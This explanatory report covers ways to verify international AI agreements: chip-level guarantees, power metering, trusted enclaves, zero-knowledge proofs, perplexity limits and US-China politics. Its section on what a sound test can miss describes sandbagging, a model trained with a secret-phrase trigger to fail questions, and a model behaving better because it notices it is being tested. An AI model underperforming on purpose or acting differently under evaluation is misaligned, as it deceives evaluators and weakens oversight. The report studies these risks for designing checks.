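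Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put the check next to each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes fitting a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. The processor could examine the chip's traffic and report only whether the work followed the agreed rules. The parties could later change those rules through software, which is why the guarantees are called flexible. Baker and colleagues class FlexHEGs with network taps and say the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip.

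A FlexHEG exposes less than a central archive of traffic, because the secret data can stay beside the chip. But it has to work in thousands of places, and a fault or hidden feature in one design could affect all of them. Some designs could also block forbidden work. A host might see this as an off switch under foreign influence, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such powers.

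### What a power meter can detect

Reruns test the work in the record, but a host could also do work it never recorded. Since all computing uses electricity, a meter outside the chips might detect this extra work without revealing any code. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work a determined cheat could hide from such a meter. Baker is also the lead author of the six-approach survey.

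The main difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the format in which the chip stores numbers, because more precise formats need more energy. The values of the numbers could also nearly double the energy used.

Even if inspectors have confirmed the format of the declared work, its cost can still range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules an operation. The host can run it cheaply, let the inspector assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Hidden operations in a simpler format may cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that declared work occupies, and *H* the hidden work, measured against that same capacity. The energy available limits *H* to

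*H* ≤ *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when it is idle. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The simpler format runs twice as fast, so

*H* ≤ 2 × (1 − *h*)

As declared work increases, the cheat can hide more energy use but has less time for hidden work. The energy and time limits meet when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and *H* is then 1.16. In this worst case, the meter could miss hidden operations even if they outnumbered those the chip could have performed by working only in the declared format.

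That figure exaggerates the danger somewhat, because it combines the most favourable value of everything the cheat might control. The hidden operations that used the least energy also multiplied zeros, which would not train a useful model. But a schedule the team designed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 only under much tighter constraints, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. If that figure held for a site of 100,000 chips, the host could still hide work equal to the full output of 5,900 chips.

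Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements from the chip's own energy counter, which an inspector would not trust. They assumed that an outside meter would be perfectly accurate and that the declared work had taken place. Their results suggest that power monitoring is a useful supplement to reruns but a poor substitute for them. Reruns can establish that the declared work happened, and the meter can then put an upper limit on how much other work was done.

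### What engineers had built by late 2026

No complete system had been tested against a government by December 2026, and most of the evidence was about individual parts. The A100 study produced measurements, but only from a single chip in a laboratory. The gateway had a detailed design but no demonstration device. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that building one would cost roughly the pay of a small engineering team for a few months, plus a fairly small amount for parts.

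Two companies had started larger trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on racks of H100s. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's demonstration. Amodo's account gives no results from either project, and the firm would benefit if governments paid for more of this work.

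A single rack also doesn't reproduce many of the difficulties of a treaty. It holds a tiny fraction of the chips in a large data centre, and one organisation can control all its cables. Nobody has yet built the monitoring system at full size, but Cankaya hopes that installation will take weeks or months and that monitoring will cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware costs.

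### Daley's objection

Daley worries more about what a rival could learn from many individually harmless answers than about an inspector stealing a model. Suppose a site reports each week only how busy its chips were and whether all the samples matched. Over a year, busy weeks might show when the developer trained its models, and sudden drops might show how often its equipment failed. The rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements, research papers and equipment purchases to predict when the next model would appear.

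The rival could also keep the reports and analyze them later with better software, so the host may release less. The inspector then becomes less certain that the host is complying. Better analysis may make up for some of the missing data, but it also makes it harder for the host to know what the reports reveal. The inspector asks for more access, and the host becomes even more cautious. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement less likely.

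In Coe and Vaynman's model, that follows only if the extra information the host gives away outweighs the reduction in the access an inspector needs. Daley gives good reasons to think it might, but no measurements, and the balance could well differ between secrets. For example, better software may reveal a lot about a developer's schedule from a year of activity reports but nothing about its model weights.

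Domestic politics can add to the pressure. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that technical evidence alone never determined how much certainty was enough. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but the cheat would have had to find a suitable site, dig the cavity and contain the explosion without anyone noticing. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imagined way of splitting up a training run as proof that verification was impossible, and demand inspections that no host would accept.

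The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejected the idea in principle, calling it a "category error" to apply the methods of counting and capping weapons to AI, which is useful throughout an economy. It added that China was behind in important areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. Daley himself expects no agreement if the leading country thinks it can stay ahead, and the institute's position is close to that.

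### The engineers' reply

Engineers respond that designers can control what a machine retains much more reliably than anyone can control what an inspector remembers. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software can check a secret without keeping or sending anything beyond the agreed result. Under the sampling scheme, each of the 300 checks produces an answer of "match" or "no match". If the host is honest and the equipment works, every answer is "match", and the inspector learns almost nothing except that the host complied.

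Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he doubts that this success would carry over to an entire monitoring system facing a hostile state. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment examines confidential data and answers a limited number of true-or-false questions from an inspector. By the paper's calculation, this limits leakage to about 80 bits per session, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

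A limit on the amount of information released protects a large model's weights well but protects plans poorly. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, contains eight trillion bits, so copying it at eighty bits per session would take 100 billion sessions. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a building does military work, and a few more could give the month in which a training run will begin.

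The engineers' reply is therefore convincing for weights, code and training data, which the inspector never needs to see. It is much less convincing for a country's capacity to mobilise, because the inspector has to check a list of chips, which reveals some of that capacity. If an agreement is meant to give each side warning of the other's plans, even the date and approximate size of a planned training run must be disclosed, so an information barrier could not hide them without defeating the agreement's purpose. The host would have to decide whether receiving the same warning from its rival was worth giving up that secrecy.

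Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from data centres that do other work, so that inspectors could watch an AI site closely without learning about the rest. This would help with new buildings, but would be expensive for a government that already runs commercial and secret jobs on the same chips. The military's own data centres would still have to be dealt with separately, and a host could use one of them for a hidden run.

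Cankaya thinks that total compute reveals too little about whether a host is obeying more detailed rules, such as a ban on using approved models for certain purposes, so he wants a record that can identify every piece of work the chips do. Such a record could serve many agreements, but it would contain customers' data and trade secrets, and the host would have to store it safely for as long as the agreement required. Checking Daley's threshold requires much less information. A host worried about espionage would have good reason to prefer that narrower record, even if the parties had to replace the equipment when the rules changed.

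Daley proposes that designers make the compliance answer separable from all other information and let the host check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this "filterability". Designers would have to test what someone could learn from repeated questions, especially in combination with outside information. This is a sensible test for the equipment, but it could not restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

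Inspectors also have to find an undeclared run before the host finishes training and copies the model, or the other side will get no warning. If a large site could reach the threshold in 29 days, inspectors would have to sample its records at least every few days and settle disputes about mismatches just as quickly. Training compute is an imperfect warning sign, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute, and some models improve when they use more computing power on each answer. The parties would therefore have to revise the threshold regularly.

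### The American and Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the discussions as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called them the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that President Trump was publicly rejecting such limits. By late October, the two sides were considering AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026).

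That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They also discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without defining it. An agreement that relied on inspection would need such definitions, because inspectors cannot check a limit that the parties have not specified.

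The most practical measure so far is an emergency channel for reporting AI incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) lists alongside the formal dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. Two days before the summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

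The channel would let the two governments warn each other without inspections. It would expose very little, since each government would choose what to report, but neither could tell whether the other's silence meant that nothing had happened. Daley's agreement would let them check, but they would have to open data centres to inspection.

Governments could test how much information verification would leak before negotiating a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks a similar group for AI would need to work in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national trials. For example, American and Chinese engineers could each try to defeat the same tap and compare how much it leaked, without connecting it to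 a working data centre.

Export controls on chips would make even a basic inventory difficult. The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. A complete Chinese list of chips could show Washington which restricted chips had reached China and in what numbers, and help it close the routes they took. China would therefore have a reason to withhold the list even if it had never carried out an undeclared training run.

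## Checking an AI model without revealing it

An inspector who knows how much computing went into a model still knows fairly little about what it can do. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, notes that California and New York use the same figure to decide which models their safety laws cover. An agreement to declare every training run above 10^26 operations would have missed these models too. Governments that want to limit what models can do therefore need someone to test them.

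When a model is tested, the developer wants to hide its weights and code, and the evaluator, who does the testing for the inspector, wants to hide the questions. A developer who knew the questions could train the model to answer them well, or to fail them if the agreement penalised ability. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains some information that would be useful to someone making one.

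The obvious ways to test a model each leave one side vulnerable to the other. An evaluator who is given the model can keep a copy. If the developer runs the test instead, it can use a different model or invent the answers, and it has to be given the questions. Sending the questions over the internet protects the model's weights, but the developer still sees the questions and the evaluator cannot tell which model answered them.

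### Fixing which model is under test

Before the test, the developer can publish a commitment, a short number that ties the developer to one model without revealing the model. The simplest is a hash of the weights, like the fingerprints that network taps make of data centre traffic. Before hashing the file, the developer adds a long random number to it, so that a rival who suspects the model is a copy of a public one can't check by hashing the public one and comparing.

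A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each fills a terabyte, and an evaluator may want to check only a small part of it. The developer can cut the file into a million pieces of one megabyte, hash each piece, hash the results in pairs, and continue pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. To prove that a piece belongs to the model, the developer reveals the piece and the 20 hashes (640 bytes in total) that lie beside its path to the top. The evaluator recalculates the path and checks that it ends at the published hash.

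A commitment takes almost no effort, but it only stops the developer from switching models after seeing the questions. The two sides still need a way to run the test.

### Running hidden questions on hidden weights

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's operator. Nvidia offers this feature on its AI chips under the name "confidential computing".

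The two sides first agree on a test program and calculate its hash. The machine loads the program into protected memory, and the processor uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a report containing the hash of what it has loaded. Both sides check the report. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only that program on that chip can read them. The program compares the weights with the published commitment, runs the model on the questions, marks the answers and releases the score, then deletes everything else.

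This is an information barrier much like the shielded cabinet of the AVNG, and it hides both sides' secrets at once. The model also runs at close to normal speed, but both sides have to trust the chip. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that simple versions of this method would soon be available, but said that existing chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

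Later research supports their doubt. In October 2025 academic researchers reported TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. In some cases the extracted keys included those that sign the reports. A host with one of these signing keys could send the evaluator a valid-looking report from a machine that was recording every question or running a different program.

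The side that keeps the machine therefore has the advantage. A developer with the machine in its building could learn the evaluator's questions and falsify the score, while an evaluator hosting it could copy the model's weights. A neutral site with guards from both sides would reduce these risks, but the protection would come largely from the guards, seals and cameras, as it does for warhead detectors.

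### Proving the calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the committed model on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the stated result came from that model's weights. This method does not require a chip that both sides trust.

This is possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer states that matrix *A* times matrix *B* equals *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The two always match if *C* is correct and almost never match if any number in *C* is wrong. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million.

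If *A* contains the weights, the developer cannot show it to the checker. Instead, the developer commits to the weights and to every intermediate result before it knows *r*. It then answers the check with random numbers mixed in, which disguise the weights much as the preloaded bubbles disguised a warhead's neutron counts. In practice, both sides can calculate *r* from a hash of the commitments, so nobody has to send it and the developer cannot choose it. Repeating the check for every step of the model ties the final answer to the committed weights.

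With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the calculation, so it has to see the questions. Such proofs suit tests whose questions can become public once the developer has committed to a model. For questions that must stay secret, the evaluator still needs a protected processor or a guarded machine.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token (a fragment of a word) for a model with seven billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to make its commitments for a model with 13 billion weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments.

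Two papers from late 2026 report much shorter proving times. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), about proving how a developer trained a model, took 15.7 seconds for a 512-token challenge on a model with 125 million weights, and 130.6 seconds on one with 13 billion. *Sable* (2026) took 92 seconds to prove a pass over about 4,000 tokens. Its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

The largest model that any of these systems handled had 13 billion weights, and the leading models are probably far larger. For a model with a trillion weights, a proof covering 512 tokens would take about 16 minutes if proof time kept growing as slowly with model size as it did in the *zkLLMPoT* experiments, and nearly three hours if it grew in proportion to the number of weights. Either would be far too slow for a company serving customers, but a treaty inspector could wait. These rough extrapolations assume that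 the machine making the proof has enough memory.

A proof's length and timing can also leak information. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a model's layers, whatever the model's dimensions, so the length does not reveal the design. *Sable* took 92.3 seconds on ordinary text and 92.5 seconds on random tokens, so an outsider who timed the proof would learn nothing about the text.

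Spot checks are much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few chosen by the checker. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same kind of calculation on a model with seven billion weights. But the 3.4-megabyte proof includes some of the model's real weights. If half of the proof were weights, and each check revealed new ones, about 8,000 checks would expose a 14-gigabyte model. A developer might accept a few checks, but not a permanent inspection system based on them.

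### Keeping perplexity above a limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal followed an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted to base such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check the scores or any penalty. A zero-knowledge proof could be used to check the scores without revealing the model.

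To measure perplexity, the developer gives the model a text of *N* tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss, also called log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

and the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability is a floor that the score must stay above.

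Suppose a text has four tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to −3.10, so *L* is 0.775 and the perplexity is 2.17. If the agreement set the floor at a loss of 0.70 (a perplexity of 2.01), the model would comply because its loss is above the floor.

That floor is close to the real figures. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's released model GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 on the company's own test data, and an unreleased model had 0.732. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

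In a real check, the developer would first commit to the model. The evaluator would then reveal a text the developer had never seen, because a developer who had it in advance could train the model to predict it badly. The developer would run the text through the model and prove that the loss was at least 0.70. The evaluator would learn only that the model had passed, and would use a new text next time.

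Perplexity suits such a proof because the text already exists, so the model doesn't have to write anything. One pass can score thousands of tokens, and the 18-day estimate for a written answer doesn't apply. At *Sable*'s speed, proving the loss on 65,536 tokens would take about 27 minutes for a model like the one it tested.

The text has to be fairly long because the loss, though exact for a given text, would differ slightly on another text of the same kind. If the losses on single tokens are independent and typically vary by 1.5 (an invented figure), the average over 4,096 tokens is uncertain by about 0.023, which would barely separate a model at 0.732 from the floor at 0.70. With 65,536 tokens, the uncertainty falls to about 0.006. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI admits its own test set is small.

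Hiding the exact score matters because even a few scores can reveal a lot. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from the 13 published scores that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A series of exact scores would likewise let a government work out how fast a rival's laboratory was improving.

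A yes-or-no answer avoids this only if the limit stays fixed, as with the mass thresholds of warhead detectors. An evaluator who could keep choosing new limits would soon work out the score.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

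One problem with using the loss is that developers can easily manipulate it. As 机器之心 reports the argument, a developer could change how it reduces the size of the adjustments made to the model near the end of training, add other training goals, or train the model on something other than predicting the next token. Each change could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To make the model look worse on a test of useful work, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

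*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the text would make the model's perplexity infinite, which would satisfy any limit. An evaluator would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one.

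A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the committed model has the stated loss, but not that the loss reflects the model's ability, which the developer may have suppressed. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out suppressed abilities. That would give the auditors much of the information the developer was using the proof to hide.

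Kaplan's other objection concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. The loss measures the model before this stage. The table compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
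| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A floor of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also fears that a limit on the loss would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could make them less safe. The evidence for this last point is preliminary and comes from four Anthropic models.

Comparing companies raises another difficulty. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, company A might split a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while company B splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.625. The total loss is 200 in both cases, so the two models predict the text equally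 well, but only company B would fall below a minimum loss of 0.70 per token. The parties could instead measure loss per character, which is 0.2 for both.

Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to dislike a crude limit per token. But Kaplan's main objections would also apply to a limit per character, and the table supports the objection about reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the same weaknesses but still favour a perplexity limit, because they expect that a third party would catch blatant manipulation and that companies could improve the rule over time. That expectation is reasonable for companies that want the limit to work, but less so for rival governments that suspect each other of looking for loopholes.

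Kaplan would combine the loss with tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could test unreleased models. This protects secrets more through the evaluators' discretion than through any information barrier, just as the chemical weapons inspectorate relies on its staff's discretion. It may work within one country, where a company can sue an evaluator who leaks its secrets, but a Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to give the same access to evaluators sent by the US government.

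### What a sound test can miss

A commitment identifies the model that the evaluator tested, but the developer might deploy a different one. This could happen without intent to cheat, because developers often update their models. Every update produces a new hash, so the parties would have to decide which changes required a new test. Scher and Thiergart suggest using protected processors to confirm that the same weights and code run in the test and in deployment. An evaluator could also pick some answers that customers received and ask for proof that the committed model produced them.

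Neither method would find a model that the developer had not declared. In November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models that were better than anything they sold, and Anthropic was using its best one internally. A company or government that wanted to hide its real abilities could submit its public model and keep a better one for its own work. To rule this out, inspectors would need an account of the developer's computing power showing that it had none to spare for a second model.

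A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to fail certain questions unless they contained a secret phrase. An evaluator who didn't know the phrase would get a low score, even though the test ran correctly on the right weights. A model might also hold back without its developer intending it to, if it recognised that it was being tested. In the Anthropic comparison that Kaplan used, the model with the best behaviour score, Fable 5.2, was also the best at noticing tests, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to being tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

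Further training can sometimes recover a hidden ability, but the evaluator would have to do it inside the barrier, with a lot of computing power and freedom to experiment. More freedom makes it harder for the developer to know what the evaluator is extracting.

Even test scores can reveal secrets. Suppose a test has 1,000 hidden questions and the model gets 640 right. The evaluator replaces one question with a blank and runs the test again. If the score falls to 639, the model knew the answer to that question, which might concern a secret weapon. The developer would not notice the change because it cannot see the questions. To prevent this, the test program could round the scores, require many questions in each category and limit how often the evaluator can run it. The overall result can also be sensitive, since a rival government that saw a high score for breaking into computers would know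 what to expect.

Releasing the answers themselves would be far riskier, because a rival could use them to train a weaker model, a practice called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

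On either account, people who never saw the weights gained something valuable by asking questions. An evaluator who could ask unlimited questions and keep the answers could do the same, and under a treaty the developer could not simply cut off access. The probabilities behind a perplexity score would be even more useful, because they show how likely the model rated each alternative as well as which one it ranked highest. A safe test would therefore release only the agreed result and limit the number of questions, even if this made it harder for the evaluator to investigate a surprising answer.

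### Which agreements could rely on such tests

Scher and Thiergart divided the problem into testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the test effective. They were fairly hopeful about the first two. On the last, they wrote that the science of evaluation was still at an early stage, so verifying many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible even if engineers solved the security problems.

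Their caution still seems right. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the evaluator has proved that it can, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do it with those questions, those tools and that amount of time. An agreement that required a model to have some ability would be fairly easy to check, but agreements about dangerous abilities need evidence that the ability is absent. Pachocki expects more capable models to become better at recognising evaluations, which may make them harder to test.

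Harack and colleagues looked at a wider range of agreements. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers could spread training over many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover it too. The table gives their conclusions.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
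|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

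One scheme that Harack and colleagues describe resembles the combination of network taps and a trusted cluster. The forecast for data centres depends on governments paying for new equipment. Its pessimistic assumptions make it more credible, but it is still a judgement about engineering that nobody has done at full scale. It also mainly concerns whether computers follow agreed rules. Confirming that a finished model lacks a dangerous ability is harder, for the reasons Scher and Thiergart give.

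Harack and colleagues expect the least progress on mobile devices used for sensitive purposes, especially weapons, where they see both technical and political obstacles. A data centre stays in one place, and inspectors can guard its doors and tap its cables. But a drone moves and may work without a network connection, and its crew could load a different model as soon as the inspectors left.

The secrets are also more dangerous to lose. The model in an armed drone determines how it recognises a target, and an enemy who could query the model, even through a barrier that gave only yes-or-no answers, might find a way to disguise targets from it. The drone's owner would also worry that a monitoring device on board might reveal the drone's position or disable it in battle. If the treaty required a person to approve each strike, inspectors would need to know what happened in combat, but only the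 army that carried out the attack would have records.

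## Chinese suspicion of location checks in Nvidia chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised suspicions that the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, could give away its location or be disabled. Monitoring devices on drones raise similar fears, but the H20 is a chip for ordinary data centres.

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

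In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to help officials find diverted chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Act would require exporters to equip powerful AI chips with "chip security mechanisms", which might include regular location checks, and to report any evidence of diversion or tampering. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

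### The summons of July 2025

In mid-July the Trump administration lifted its block on Nvidia's H20 sales to China. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, hidden functions that could let a manufacturer switch on a microphone or collect data. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and hand over supporting documents.

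The regulator gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". Neither is evidence that anyone had found such a function in an H20. Chinese experts quoted the next day were more careful. One, who sits on an advisory committee of the industry ministry, discussed what would happen "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

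Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* repeated the denial and argued against adding such functions. It compared a built-in off switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

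The regulator may have had evidence that it kept secret, but it would have gained a great deal by publishing proof of a backdoor. The government wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips.

On 13 August Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. According to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, they put the trackers in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. This shows that the American government was willing to hide a tracker in a commercial product, much as its technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. The trackers were separate from the chips, however, so they don't show that the chips could track themselves.

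### Sales and legislation up to December 2026

By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Washington later allowed sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. Tang and Tran found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that this did not seem to be changing China's drive to build its own chips.

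By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). American restrictions and Chinese industrial policy both affected these sales, so nobody can say how much the suspicion of backdoors cost Nvidia.

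The Chip Security Act advanced despite the Chinese complaint. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether an exported chip has been diverted. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a smuggler who knew when an audit was due could move the chips beforehand.

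The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

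Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports Foster's account. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covered more than 100,000 chips and estimated their location from operating data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

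In July 2026 congressional leaders moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

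### How a signal delay shows where a chip is

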